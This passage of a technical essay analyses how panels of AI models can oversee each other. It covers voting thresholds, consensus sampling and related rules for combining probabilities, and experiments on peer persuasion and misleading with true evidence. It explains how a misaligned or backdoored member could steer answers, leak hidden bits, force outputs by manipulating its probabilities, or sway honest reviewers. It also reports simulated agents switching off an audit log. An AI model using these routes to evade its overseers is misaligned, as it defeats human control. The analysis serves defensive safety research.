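Unforgeable signatures remove this limit, because each lieutenant can show the other the order the commander signed. But the limit returns if messages can take arbitrarily long, because members can't tell a silent member from a slow one. To see why, suppose m of the n members are misaligned and a result needs Q votes. The honest members must be able to reach the quota without the others, so Q can be at most n − m. Two opposite results must not both reach the quota, even if every misaligned member votes for both. There could then be n + m votes in total, so 2Q must be greater than n + m. Both conditions can hold only if n is greater than 3m.

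A central count prevents anyone from voting twice. A simple majority rule then works as long as most members are honest and vote the same way, because they can reach the quota by themselves and the misaligned members cannot. A group of nine can therefore tolerate four misaligned members with a central count but only two without one.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) also uses majority voting with 2f + 1 models to tolerate f faulty ones, on the grounds that the models' errors are not adversarial. That assumption is unnecessary if the votes are counted centrally, since f + 1 correct votes beat f wrong ones whatever caused the errors. The rule does need the honest members to agree on the right answer. Lamport and colleagues remark that a few traitors can change a majority decision only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither plan could be called bad. That reasoning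 does not carry over to a safety panel, because a dangerous payment is still dangerous when honest reviewers are divided over it.

Even below the one-third limit, language models often fail to agree. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of Qwen3 agents to settle on a number by exchanging proposals, and ended each discussion when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop. With no hostile agents, only 41.6% of runs ended in valid agreement. The researchers also tested groups with hostile agents, which mainly prevented decisions in this setting. Most failures were discussions that ran out of time, and the group rarely settled on a corrupted value.

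Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, found that a simple program can restore agreement. They gave 15 honest agents a similar task alongside two hostile ones, and ran it ten times at each of three settings of the models' randomness. The honest agents agreed in eight runs at one setting, one run at another and none at the third. When a program removed the two highest and two lowest proposals before each honest agent saw them, the honest agents agreed in all 30 runs. The hostile agents were easy to filter out because they proposed extreme values. Agents that stayed within the range of the honest agents' proposals might have been harder to stop.

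## Sampling one answer from several models' probabilities

Voting works when models choose from a short list of answers. If nine models each write a page, they will almost certainly write nine different pages, and no page will get more than one vote. An operator can still measure how far the models agree, because a language model can calculate how likely it would be to write any given page, including one that another model wrote. A rule that combines these probabilities can produce a single answer for the group, but some rules give one misaligned model almost complete control over that answer.

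### Mixtures, products and medians

Suppose three models can each give answer A, B or C, and only C is unsafe. The first model gives A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The second gives A and B with probability 0.5 each. The third is misaligned and can assign any probabilities to the three answers.

Picking one of three models at random to answer averages their probabilities for each answer. With k models, a single misaligned one can choose the output with probability 1/k. If the third model always gives the unsafe answer C and the other two give only safe answers, a third of the answers are unsafe.

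Another rule multiplies the models' probabilities for each output, then rescales the products to add up to one. Any model can then veto an output by giving it probability zero. Because of the rescaling, a model can also force an output by vetoing all the others. Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, so suppose each safe model gives C a probability of one in a million. If the third model vetoes A and B, only C remains, and the rescaling raises its probability to one. Taking the lowest of the three probabilities for each output and rescaling has the same weakness.

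The pointwise median is safer. It takes the median of the three models' probabilities for each output, then rescales the medians to sum to 1. If most of the models are safe, each median lies between the lowest and highest probabilities that the safe models give. When the third model always gives C and the safe models never do, the medians are 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C. After rescaling, the group gives A 56% of the time, B 44% and never C.

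This protection depends on overlap, the probability mass that the safe models have in common. It is calculated by adding up, over all outputs, the lowest probability that any safe model gives each output. Here the overlap is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. Kalai and colleagues prove that, when most of the models are safe, the median rule's risk is at most the sum of the safe models' risks divided by their overlap.

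The bound becomes useless when the overlap is tiny. Suppose one safe model almost always gives A, the other almost always gives B, and each gives C one time in a million. If the misaligned model always gives C, the medians for A and B are practically zero, and the rescaling makes C almost certain. The operator cannot directly check whether the overlap is tiny without knowing which models are safe. There is also no known efficient way to sample from the median distribution.

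### Protection against copying

Kalai and colleagues instead propose a method that grew out of work on copyright. Generative models sometimes reproduce texts or images from their training data. To prevent this, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, 2023) split the data in two so that each protected work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. Their CP-Δ algorithm then takes either the minimum or the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of the two models' probabilities for each output, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

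A memorised text is likely only under the model that trained on it, so combining the models suppresses it. In one of the CP-Δ paper's examples, each model outputs its own memorised text half the time and otherwise draws from a distribution that both models share. Both versions of CP-Δ return only the shared distribution. In the version that uses the minimum of the two models' probabilities, the combined model is at most 1/Δ times as likely to reproduce a work as the model that wasn't trained on it, where Δ is the overlap between the two models. Δ is 0.5 in this example, so the combined model is at most twice as likely to reproduce the work.

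Vyas and colleagues also tested a version that draws from a model trained on all the data and rejects suspicious outputs. They added copies of two pictures to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, until the copies made up about 2% of the training set. The method rejected any picture that the full model was more than 2⁵⁰⁰ times as likely to produce as either model trained on half the data. It rejected 3.5% of pictures, and none of 2,000 accepted pictures was a copy.

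Even a limit of 2⁵⁰⁰ can protect against copying, because a model is extremely unlikely to reproduce a long work by accident. Vyas and colleagues estimate that a model that had never seen a particular picture would produce it with a probability of around 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, which is still tiny when multiplied by 2⁵⁰⁰. But a harmful output can be much shorter, and therefore much more probable. If a safe model approves a fraudulent payment one time in a million, a multiplier of a million is enough to remove all protection.

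Copyright protection also assumes that neither model is hostile. A misaligned model could use the rescaled minimum to force an output, as in the example with A, B and C. To prevent this, Kalai and colleagues' consensus sampling averages several of the lowest probabilities instead of using only the lowest, and it abstains after a fixed number of attempts instead of rescaling what remains.

### How consensus sampling works

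The operator supplies k models and chooses two numbers. The first, s, is how many of the models the operator assumes to be safe, without having to know which. The second, R, is the maximum number of attempts. Each attempt has three steps:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives y, and sort these probabilities from lowest to highest.
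3. Return y with probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities divided by the average of all k.

If all R attempts fail, the algorithm abstains. An output that only one model would plausibly produce has a low ratio in step 3, so the algorithm usually rejects it. If all the models give an output the same probability, its ratio is 1 and the algorithm always accepts it.

The proof that this limits risk starts with step 1, which draws y with probability equal to the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying by the ratio in step 3 cancels that average, so a single attempt returns y with probability equal to the average of the s lowest. This second average cannot exceed the average over any s models, including the safest s. Summing over all unsafe outputs shows that the chance of one attempt returning something unsafe is at most the average risk of the safest s models. With R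 attempts, the total risk is at most R times that average risk.

The argument works for every possible set of unsafe outputs, so the operator doesn't have to define or recognise them. But the safe models' risk has to be much smaller than 1/R. With 1,000 attempts, an average risk of one in a billion gives an overall risk of at most one in a million, while an average risk of one in a thousand gives no guarantee.

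In the example with three models, the operator sets s to 2. If the third model always gives C and the safe models never do, the probabilities for A are 0, 0.5 and 0.6, and the two lowest average 0.25. The same average is 0.2 for B and 0 for C. Each attempt therefore returns an answer with probability 0.45, and that answer is never C. With R attempts, the algorithm abstains with probability 0.55ᴿ, which is 55% for one attempt, 5% for five and 0.25% for ten.

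Consensus sampling also works in the case where the median fails. If the safe models almost never agree and each gives C one time in a million, the algorithm has at most a one in 10,000 chance of returning C in 100 attempts. Otherwise, it abstains.

### Choosing how many models to trust

The number s works much like a quota. On a panel of nine, an output that the honest models never produce can get through only if at least 10 − s members give it some probability. Blocking every answer takes s members, who must give zero probability to every answer the others might produce. The two thresholds add up to ten, as they did for flags that block an action. With s at 8, two misaligned models can get such an output through, but it takes eight to block everything. With s at 5, either attack takes five.

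Suppose s is 5, the honest models all have the same distribution, and the misaligned ones all give a single unsafe output that the honest models never produce. With four misaligned models, each attempt returns an honest answer with probability 1/5 and otherwise fails. If one more model is misaligned, each attempt instead returns the unsafe output with probability 1/5 and never returns an honest answer.

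If the operator sets s to 4, five misaligned models can block every answer but can't insert one of their own. The risk guarantee therefore doesn't require most of the models to be safe, but reliably getting an answer does.

Kalai and colleagues point out that this protection is better suited to backdoors than to jailbreaks. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, and an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k − s models. A jailbreak is a prompt that bypasses a model's safety training. Some jailbreaks work on many models at once, and if every model gives the unsafe output, consensus sampling does too.

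The operator also has to trust the reported probabilities, because the analysis would not apply to a misaligned model that could report false ones. For language models, a program can check that the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one.

### What a misaligned model can still steer

Consensus sampling limits how much a misaligned model can change the answer, as well as how often the answer is unsafe. Kalai and colleagues prove that its results have the same distribution as those of a procedure that draws R outputs, each from a safe model picked at random, and then returns one of them or abstains. The misaligned models affect only which of these R + 1 options the procedure takes, so they control at most log₂(R + 1) bits of information. That is one bit for a single attempt (R = 1), four bits for 15 attempts and ten bits for 1,023.

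This limit is useful against steganography, which means hiding secret messages in ordinary text or pictures. A 16-digit credit card number contains about 53 bits. A model that hides four bits in each answer would need at least 14 answers to leak it, whereas a model that writes alone could hide the whole number in one. But the limit applies to each prompt separately, so a group that answers thousands of prompts a day could still leak a lot.

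A few bits can also be enough to decide an ordinary question. Suppose the third model always gives B, a safe answer that suits its purposes. The two lowest probabilities for B are now 0.4 and 0.5, which average 0.45, while those for A still average 0.25. B's share of the answers rises to 0.45/0.70, or 64%, although the two safe models would give it 45% of the time on average. The share rises because the misaligned model makes A harder to accept. With a single attempt, the group still gives B 45% of the time, but it gives A only 25% of the time and abstains the other 30%. Further attempts replace many of those abstentions with answers, most of them B.

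The table compares the four rules. In the first column, the third model always gives C, and each safe model gives C one time in a million. In the second column, the third model always gives B.

| Rule | Answers that are C | Answers that are B |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 33% | 63% |
| Rescaled product | 100% | 100% |
| Rescaled median | 0.0001% | 50% |
| Consensus sampling, when it answers | 0.0002% | 64% |

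Consensus sampling is far better than a mixture at keeping out an answer that the safe models would almost never give, but no better at preventing a misaligned model from favouring one of their usual answers. The median limits that favouritism better because it keeps B's share between the 40% and 50% that the safe models would give. Consensus sampling therefore does little for an operator who worries about biased recommendations rather than rare disasters.

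Consensus sampling will also almost certainly reject a brilliant solution that only one of the models would ever produce. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss because the exceptional model could also be the malicious one. Their example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US standards agency NIST adopted and that turned out to contain a backdoor planted by the National Security Agency.

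### Overlap and abstention

If each attempt returns an answer with probability Z, the algorithm abstains only when all R attempts fail, which has probability (1 − Z)ᴿ. Misaligned models can lower Z, but only to a limited extent if most models are safe. Suppose s of the k models are assumed safe, and let a = k − s be the number of remaining models. Among all groups of a + 1 safe models, take the one with the largest overlap. Kalai and colleagues prove that Z is at least that overlap divided by s.

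The bound holds because, for any output, at most a of the k models can give it a probability above the s-th lowest. At least one of any a + 1 models must therefore be at or below the s-th lowest probability, so that probability is at least the minimum over those a + 1 models. It has weight 1/s in the average in step 3, and summing over all outputs gives the bound. In the example with three models, the bound is 0.9/2 = 0.45. Z equals this bound when the third model always gives C, so no other attack could cause more abstentions.

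Kalai and colleagues define a method's worst-case ratio as the probability that it gives an output divided by the average probability that s of the models give it, for the output and the set of s models that make this ratio largest. Any method that always answers has a worst-case ratio of at least 1/Z. For each R, consensus sampling is Pareto optimal, which means that any other method must either abstain more often or have a higher worst-case ratio. The median can still limit steering better, as in the table, because the worst-case ratio treats every set of s models as possibly the safe one, including sets that contain the misaligned model.

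Long texts are the main obstacle. Small differences in style accumulate, so two models that agree closely on each word may have almost no overlap on a whole page. Suppose a text is a series of independent choices between two options. One safe model takes the first option with probability 0.6, and the other safe model takes it with probability 0.5, as with A and B. The table shows the overlap between their complete texts and how many attempts are needed to keep abstention at or below 1% when a third model tries to block every answer.

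| Choices in the text | Overlap | Attempts needed | Limit on steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 8 | 3.2 bits |
| 10 | 0.74 | 10 | 3.5 bits |
| 100 | 0.31 | 27 | 4.8 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.0014 | about 6,400 | 12.6 bits |

With 1,000 choices, the group needs thousands of drafts for each answer, and the guarantee allows a risk thousands of times the safe models' average. Every model must also calculate the probability of each draft.

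Real texts may be less extreme than this because the choices within a text are not independent. If a draft starts with one style of punctuation, a good model will probably continue in that style even if it would have started with another. Kalai and colleagues make this point, but they also note that Vyas and colleagues found little overlap in long texts even between models trained in the same way.

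Kalai and colleagues used synthetic distributions over a hypercube (the set of all texts made of two-way choices) in one experiment and the image generator Janus-Pro in the other. Neither tests how often the method would abstain when language models write long answers.

Short answers are more promising. For yes/no decisions, overlap depends only on how closely the models agree on the probability of yes. The four models that Liu tested all gave the same answer to 93.5% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, 53% of the harder problems in OlympiadBench, and 33% of the problems in AIME-2024, a competition for strong students. These figures count matching answers, not overlap, but they suggest that overlap shrinks as questions get harder, even if the answer is only a number.

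When a model reasons before answering, the probability of its final answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it, which is impractical to calculate. An operator who includes the reasoning in the output can calculate the probability, but must again compare long texts.

Kalai and colleagues suggest designing groups for overlap. For example, several large models could each write a short hint, and a small model that the operator trusts not to hide messages could write the answer. The large models could then check the answer. A misaligned model could still mislead the small one through its hint.

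The operator can also loosen the acceptance test by multiplying the ratio in step 3 by 2ᴸ, capping the result at 1. This makes abstention much rarer but multiplies the permitted risk by 2ᴸ and lets the misaligned models control another L bits. Kalai and colleagues argue that the risk may be smaller in practice, because a misaligned model without information about the safe models' distributions could not easily exploit the looser test.

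### A version that always answers

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, try to remove abstention altogether. Their method, Reliable Consensus Sampling, starts with the same R attempts. If all of them fail, it keeps the s rejected outputs with the highest acceptance ratios, or all R if R is smaller than s. For each output it keeps, it adds up the n − s highest probabilities that the n models give that output. It then returns the output with the largest sum.

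The last step can favour a misaligned model because it relies on the highest probabilities, which such a model can most easily inflate. In the example with three models, suppose the third always gives C and the safe models never do. With one attempt, the method returns the first draw, so C appears a third of the time, as in a mixture. With two attempts, both fail 30% of the time, and the final comparison selects C whenever it is one of the rejected outputs. The method then gives C on 26% of prompts, whereas consensus sampling never gives it. The risk falls quickly with more attempts in this example, but only because the safe models overlap so much.

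*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* reports a simulation in which the "safe rate" rose from 20.4% with consensus sampling to 82.9% with the paper's new method when fewer than half of the models were unsafe. The safe distributions came from three Qwen models responding to harmful requests, and the unsafe ones were altered copies of those distributions.

| Setting and method | Safe rate | Abstentions | Remainder |
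|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority, consensus sampling | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
| Unsafe minority, new method | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Colluding unsafe models, consensus sampling | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
| Colluding unsafe models, new method | 67.9% | 0% | 32.1% |

The share of prompts that got an answer from an unsafe model more than doubled, from 7.8% to 17.1%. Some of those answers may be harmless, because the safe rate is the share of final responses that came from safe models, regardless of what the responses contain. In the example where the third model always gives B, 34% of the answers that consensus sampling returns come from the misaligned model, yet all of them are safe. The simulation therefore can't show whether the new method gives more or fewer unsafe answers.

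In the simulation, the new method returned more answers from unsafe models per prompt, but the share of given answers that came from safe models rose from 72% to 83%. The headline figure rose much more, mostly because it counts each abstention as a failure. By that standard, even picking a model at random would beat consensus sampling, since more than half of the models in this setting were safe.

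The theoretical guarantee has a gap as well. Cui and colleagues bound the risk by

R · μ + (1 − Z)ᴿ · ρ.

μ is the average risk of the safe models, and ρ is the probability that the final comparison returns something unsafe. The second term is negligible only if Z is large enough for the number of attempts, R. They treat it as negligible because Z is greater than zero, but (1 − Z)ᴿ is the rate at which consensus sampling would abstain, which averaged 72% in their simulation with an unsafe minority. Their guarantee also limits R to the number of models. With nine models, and so at most nine attempts, Z would have to be at least 0.54 to bring (1 − Z)⁹ below 0.1%.

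The bound therefore requires a minimum overlap. Kalai and colleagues' optimality theorem leads to the same conclusion, since any method that always answers has a worst-case ratio of at least 1/Z, which grows without limit as Z approaches zero. An operator who cannot ensure enough overlap must accept either abstentions or a weaker guarantee.

Cui and colleagues also describe a compromise in which the system tosses a coin after R failures to decide whether to abstain or make the final comparison. In another addition, if someone later finds that an answer was unsafe, the system identifies the model that gave it the highest probability and excludes that model from the group for similar tasks. In the simulation, about 90% of the models identified this way were unsafe. The method works only for harms that someone eventually notices, so it would miss a well-hidden message.

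### Combining models one token at a time

Consensus sampling evaluates complete texts. Combining the models' probabilities for each next token takes much less computation and always produces an answer, but the combined output can then shift towards one model a little with each token. Vyas and colleagues applied the minimum version of CP-Δ to each token with two language models of 350 million parameters. The combined model predicted text slightly better than either original, and its average divergence bound was 0.228 bits per token.

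If this bound grows evenly with length, it reaches 228 bits over 1,000 tokens. That may be acceptable for copyright, because the same models' text had about 3.2 bits of uncertainty per token, which makes an accidental copy of 1,000 tokens far less likely than 2⁻²²⁸. But the bound does not protect against a harmful output that a safe model gives one time in a million, or about 2⁻²⁰.

In practice, combining the models' probabilities for each token with equal weights does not even reliably prevent copying. Once a text has started to follow a passage that one model has memorised, that model puts nearly all its probability on the passage's next word, while the other spreads its probability over many words. The geometric mean then tends to follow the first model. *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (Abad, Donhauser and colleagues, 2024) corrects this with CP-Fuse,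 a method that gives less weight to whichever model assigns the higher probability to the text so far.

To test CP-Fuse, Abad and colleagues overtrained pairs of models until they reproduced their training data. They measured the longest exact copies, averaging over the worst 5% of cases. On one half of a set of Python programs, these copies averaged about 1,470 characters for the model trained on that half, 273 when the two models were combined with equal weights, and 70 with CP-Fuse. CP-Fuse did not reduce quality on a separate set of programming problems, solving 47% of them, compared with 43% and 42% for the two original models.

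The correction that prevents copying would be dangerous with a misaligned model. Abad and colleagues prove that, at each step, CP-Fuse either balances the two models' expected log-probabilities for the text or takes the next token entirely from the model that has given the text so far the lower probability. A misaligned model could therefore give very low probabilities to a few harmless words, so that its probability for the text fell far below the other model's. CP-Fuse would then take the next word from the misaligned model alone, unless the other model gave that word a probability low enough to more than close the gap. CP-Fuse is designed for models that may have memorised different texts, not for a model that manipulates its probabilities.

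A more recent method avoids this problem by fixing in advance which model to trust. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase et al., 2026) combines a capable "risky" model with a weaker "safe" one trained only on openly licensed text. The operator sets a budget for how far the combined distribution may diverge from the safe model's over the whole text. At each token, the method takes a weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities, staying as close to the risky model as the remaining budget allows. Where the models agree, it uses little of the budget, which leaves more for later tokens. It also starts with a smaller budget if the prompt looks like something the risky model has memorised.

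Across six pairs of models, Anchored Decoding closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the risky model and the safe one, while keeping the text nearly as fluent and factual as the risky model's. With a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters and a risky one of 70 billion, generation took 1.1 times as long.

The budget holds no matter what probabilities the risky model gives, so the guarantee would survive if that model were misaligned. But the operator has to know that the other model is safe, which consensus sampling does not require. The usual budget is also weaker than it looks, because it limits the average divergence (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) instead of the largest. Suppose the safe model gives a harmful output about one time in a million. An average budget of nine bits lets the combined model give that output half the time. A nine-bit limit on every output would allow it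 at most 512 times in a million. He and colleagues show that their guarantee also works with this stricter limit, which an operator would need against a misaligned model that waits for a single important case.

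## When members read one another's arguments

If members confer before they vote, a misaligned member can have more influence than a calculation from the voting rule shows, because it can change other members' votes as well as cast its own.

### The effect of one speaker on nine reviewers

Suppose one of the nine reviewers is misaligned and always votes wrongly, and the others read its argument before they vote. The argument sometimes persuades a reviewer who would have been right, so each of the eight honest reviewers is now right 60% of the time instead of 70%. Their errors remain independent.

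| What the misaligned model does | Competence of the honest voters | Panel's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (nine honest voters) | 0.7 | 90.1% |
| Votes without speaking | 0.7 | 80.6% |
| Speaks without voting (nine honest voters) | 0.6 | 73.3% |
| Speaks and votes | 0.6 | 59.4% |

The misaligned model's vote alone lowers the panel's accuracy by 9.5 percentage points. Its argument lowers accuracy by another 21.2 points, although it changes only 0.8 votes per case on average, or one in seven of the votes that would have been right. The argument has a larger effect than the vote because it can influence eight members at once. Even without a vote, the misaligned model would lower the panel's accuracy by 17 points.

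The damage also depends on which votes change. Suppose the argument fails completely in six cases out of seven and convinces every honest reviewer in the seventh. Each honest reviewer is still right 60% of the time, but the panel is right 69.1% of the time instead of 59.4%. The misaligned member does less harm on average, but it controls the outcome in a seventh of all cases.

A speaker that can choose which members to persuade is more dangerous. If it can turn one correct vote into a wrong one in every case, the panel is right 55.2% of the time. If it can turn two, the panel is right 25.5% of the time, and if it can turn three, 5.8%.

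### How easily one model changes another's answer

Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, measured how far a single dissenting peer can move a model. They gave seven open-weight models three tasks with two possible answers each: detecting sarcasm, judging sentiment and answering commonsense questions. Each model first answered alone and explained its answer. Where two models disagreed, one of them then saw the other's answer and explanation next to its own and answered again. Ten repetitions of each step showed how much the probability of each answer had shifted. The resulting score runs from 0, when the listener never moves, to 1, when it always switches. (Laustsen and colleagues call this score influence, but it measures persuasion, not how often a vote is pivotal.)

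Most scores were above 0.5. Gemma 27B was the easiest model to persuade, with averages between 0.78 and 0.89 on the three tasks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was the hardest to persuade on the sarcasm task, at 0.28. Scores varied more with the model being persuaded than with the model doing the persuading. In two of the three model families tested, the smaller model was at least as persuasive as the larger one when the two disagreed, so an operator can't assume that a weak model is harmless in a discussion.

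Testing each member on its own doesn't reveal which ones will change their answers after reading another member's argument. Gemma 27B gave the same answer in all ten attempts on 99.95% of the sarcasm texts, yet it usually switched after reading one opposing explanation. In about 7% to 15% of exchanges, depending on the task, the argument made the model reading it more confident in its original answer.

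A score of 0.5 would be disastrous on the panel of nine, because half of the right votes would become wrong and the honest reviewers' competence would fall to 0.35. But a reviewer on a panel usually hears from honest members too.

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*. One model, the representative, read the answers and reasons of five peers and made the final decision. The researchers told between zero and five of the peers to argue for the same wrong answer. The six models in each group were copies of one model. The table gives the representative's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with ten options each, averaged over its 14 subjects.

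| Adversarial peers | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No peers at all | 55.9% | 54.9% | 46.4% |
| 0 of 5 | 60.7% | 57.9% | 46.6% |
| 1 of 5 | 58.9% | 57.1% | 46.7% |
| 2 of 5 | 56.8% | 53.9% | 45.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 48.8% | 39.4% | 31.3% |
| 4 of 5 | 35.6% | 26.8% | 18.2% |
| 5 of 5 | 25.2% | 19.5% | 10.0% |

One adversary lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only 1.8 points, leaving it still more accurate than when it answered alone. Accuracy fell sharply once adversaries were in the majority. Even then, reading the arguments was safer than taking a majority vote. With three adversaries among the five peers, GPT-4o was right almost half the time, while the adversaries would have won every vote.

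One peer may have had so much more effect in Laustsen and colleagues' tests because no other peer was there to contradict it. The tasks and models also differed, so the comparison is rough. Still, an operator should be wary of a chain in which each member reads only the previous member's argument, since whoever follows a misaligned member would see no other argument.

Adversaries' influence depended on which model they were and how long their arguments were, as well as on their number. When Qwen2.5-7B had to decide whether a request needed an external tool, it was right 57.8% of the time with one adversary of the same model and 50.7% with GPT-4o as the lone adversary. On one group of questions, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy was about ten points lower when the lone adversary wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence. A capable or verbose member can therefore have more influence than its share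 of the group suggests.

The instructions in this experiment probably encouraged conformity, because they told the representative to base its answer on the other agents' responses. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. But reasoning before answering did not remove the problem. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, answered 98.8% of one group of questions correctly when one of its five peers was an adversary, but only 66.8% when three were.

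Some newer models are harder to lead into breaking rules. *The Troy Moment* (2026) reports tests in which agents on a shared message board learned that a peer had broken a rule. Neither of two recent models, Fable and Sol, copied the violation, whether or not the peer had been punished. Fable often treated an unpunished violation as a trap in its written reasoning. Each condition had only six or seven trials of Fable, and refusing to copy a violation is different from seeing through a false argument.

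### Debate against voting

Researchers first had models debate to make them more accurate, and many early results looked good. But they usually compared the debate with one answer from one model, which credits the debate with any improvement that comes simply from asking several times. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies for this problem. A group of communicating models had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those the advantage disappeared when the single model could also answer repeatedly.

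Choi and colleagues' 2025 experiments, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyses, separate the two effects most clearly. Across 14 combinations of model and test, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average. A majority vote of five agents' initial answers was right 74.7% of the time, but after the agents debated, their final answer was right 71.5% of the time. Discussion therefore lowered accuracy by about three points, even though no member was misaligned.

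A simple model explains how honest discussion can lower accuracy. In each round, suppose a wrong member switches to the right answer with probability a, and a right member switches to the wrong one with probability b. Competence p then changes by

(1 − p)a − pb,

which is negative whenever p is above a/(a + b). The better the members already are, the more right answers they have to lose. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.1, the threshold is about 0.67. One round would raise the competence of reviewers who start at 0.5 to 0.55, but lower that of reviewers who start at 0.7 to 0.69. This fits Laustsen and colleagues' finding that reading a peer's answer improved performance mostly on sarcasm, their hardest task, and generally lowered it on sentiment, an easy one.

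A misaligned speaker makes b larger and a smaller. With b at 0.2 and a at 0.133, one round lowers each honest reviewer's chance of being right from 0.7 to 0.6, the figure in the worked example. A second round lowers it to 0.53 and a third to 0.49. Counting the misaligned member's own vote, the panel is right 59.4% of the time after one round, 43.8% after two and 33.9% after three. The formula shows why the number of rounds matters, but it treats both probabilities as constant, whereas Ko and colleagues found that models give way much more often to a majority.

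Discussion helps most when members have different evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if everyone has the same evidence, members' messages to one another can't add information about the right answer, although the extra computation may still help them use the evidence they have. When the evidence is divided, discussion can be essential. Suppose three members each see one coin toss, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Two members who share what they saw can still only guess, but all three together can work out the answer with certainty.

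Models sometimes fail to pool their evidence. When *PACE* divided the evidence among models, debate did better than a vote that used less compute, but worse than a placebo debate with mismatched messages and worse than random guessing among the four options.

Communication among members is more promising for searching than for judging. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a coordinating group of Mythos Preview agents found 266 software vulnerabilities, while agents working separately found 21. The group used about four times as much text, so it found roughly three times as many vulnerabilities for the same amount of text. About half of the group's vulnerabilities were outside the code that the separate agents had been told to search, which accounts for much of the difference. A panel can check a reported vulnerability by testing the software, but it usually has no such test for an argument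 about whether an action is safe.

### Misleading a panel with true statements

Checking each statement for truth does not stop a misaligned member from misleading the others. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), language models selected and arranged true material about six news events to suggest a particular rumour without stating it. In one example, the posts mentioned a police officer near the start of an account of an attack and later reported the officer's death. Models that read the posts concluded that the officer was the first victim, which no post had said.

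Hu and colleagues tested 14 models on 1,090 rumours, and 12 of the models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. The researchers then compared two ways of combining five reports on the same posts, all written by separate runs of one model. A majority vote accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the type of model. A separate judge model that read the posts and all five reports accepted between 57.7% and 69.5%. Reviewing the reasoning was therefore only slightly better than counting votes, probably because the reports repeated the same plausible mistake.

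The manipulator in this experiment was outside the panel, but a misaligned member that gathers the evidence could mislead the panel in the same way. Secret voting would not help, since every member would already have read the misleading selection of evidence. A panel of different models might do somewhat better than five runs of one model, but most of the 14 models accepted most of the rumours.

Hu and colleagues had more success with a monitor that checks whether any single post directly supports the claim. Telling models the result made their decisions 5.6 to 29.0 points more accurate. The monitor flagged 91% of the misleading selections and 4% of ordinary reports on the same events. But because it checks each post separately, it can also flag a true claim that follows only from several posts together. It found direct support for only 39% of the claims in a comparison group that were not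 rumours.

### Finding the messages behind a decision

An operator who keeps the transcript can try to work out which messages changed the result. Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, does this by removing messages and asking the deciding model again. If h(S) is the model's support for an action after it reads the set of messages S, measured in log-odds, then for message i in the full set M:

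necessity = h(M) − h(M without i)

sufficiency = h(i alone) − h(no messages)

Testing whether a message is necessary is like testing whether a vote is pivotal, and both tests can miss influence that is shared. In a vote of eight to one, no single vote is pivotal. Likewise, if three messages make the same false claim, removing any one of them may change nothing, because the other two remain. A misaligned member can therefore make each of its messages look unimportant by repeating itself. Chidichimo's method tests groups of messages as well as single ones and looks for the smallest group whose removal withdraws the support.

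In 1,670 constructed conversations that led a model to break a rule, removing the chosen group of messages cut the violation rate from 93% to 6%, while removing the same number of messages at random left it at 88%. Removing only the most necessary message left the rate at 45%. When each of three messages gave enough support on its own, the rate was 99% after removing one of them and 10% after removing the chosen group.

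The method also worked on conversations that agents had written themselves. In a simulated software deployment, agents sometimes broke the rules by switching off the audit log. Of the 485 such violations that the method could analyse, 61% depended on redundant messages. Removing the messages the method chose cut the violation rate from 98% to 9% when the agents decided again.

In another test, closer to the case of a misaligned speaker, adversarial agents repeatedly claimed that a participant in a scheduling task was away all week. Agents that had believed them gave the false answer 58% of the time when asked again with the full conversation, and 2% of the time after the removals. Removing only the most necessary message lowered the rate only to 50%.

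The method finds what supports a decision, good or bad. In recorded games of Among Us, where players try to vote out hidden impostors, removing the items the method chose reduced correct votes against an impostor from 92% to 54%. Removing them also reduced wrong votes against a particular innocent player from 89% to 39%, but 63% of the new votes still went to innocent players. An operator therefore needs another way to tell which decisions need correcting.

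To estimate one member's total effect, an operator could remove everything that member wrote, have the others vote again, and then change the member's own vote. This takes one new vote per member instead of one per message. It would still miss claims that honest members had repeated. Chidichimo found another agent's message directly in the explanation for 74% of the deployment violations. The share rose to 95% after also tracing the messages behind the deciding agent's own earlier replies.

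### Sealed votes and limited discussion

The surest protection is to collect the votes before members see one another's arguments, and to count only those votes. The misaligned member can then influence the decision only through its own vote, but the panel loses any benefit of discussion.

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) simulates 100 agents voting on what to admit to a shared knowledge base. Keeping votes hidden until voting closed raised precision, the share of accepted items that deserved acceptance, by 8.2 to 8.6 points. The agents followed seven set types of behaviour, so the result depends on how readily Johnson programmed them to copy visible votes. The simulation did not test the discussion that Johnson's design includes before the vote.

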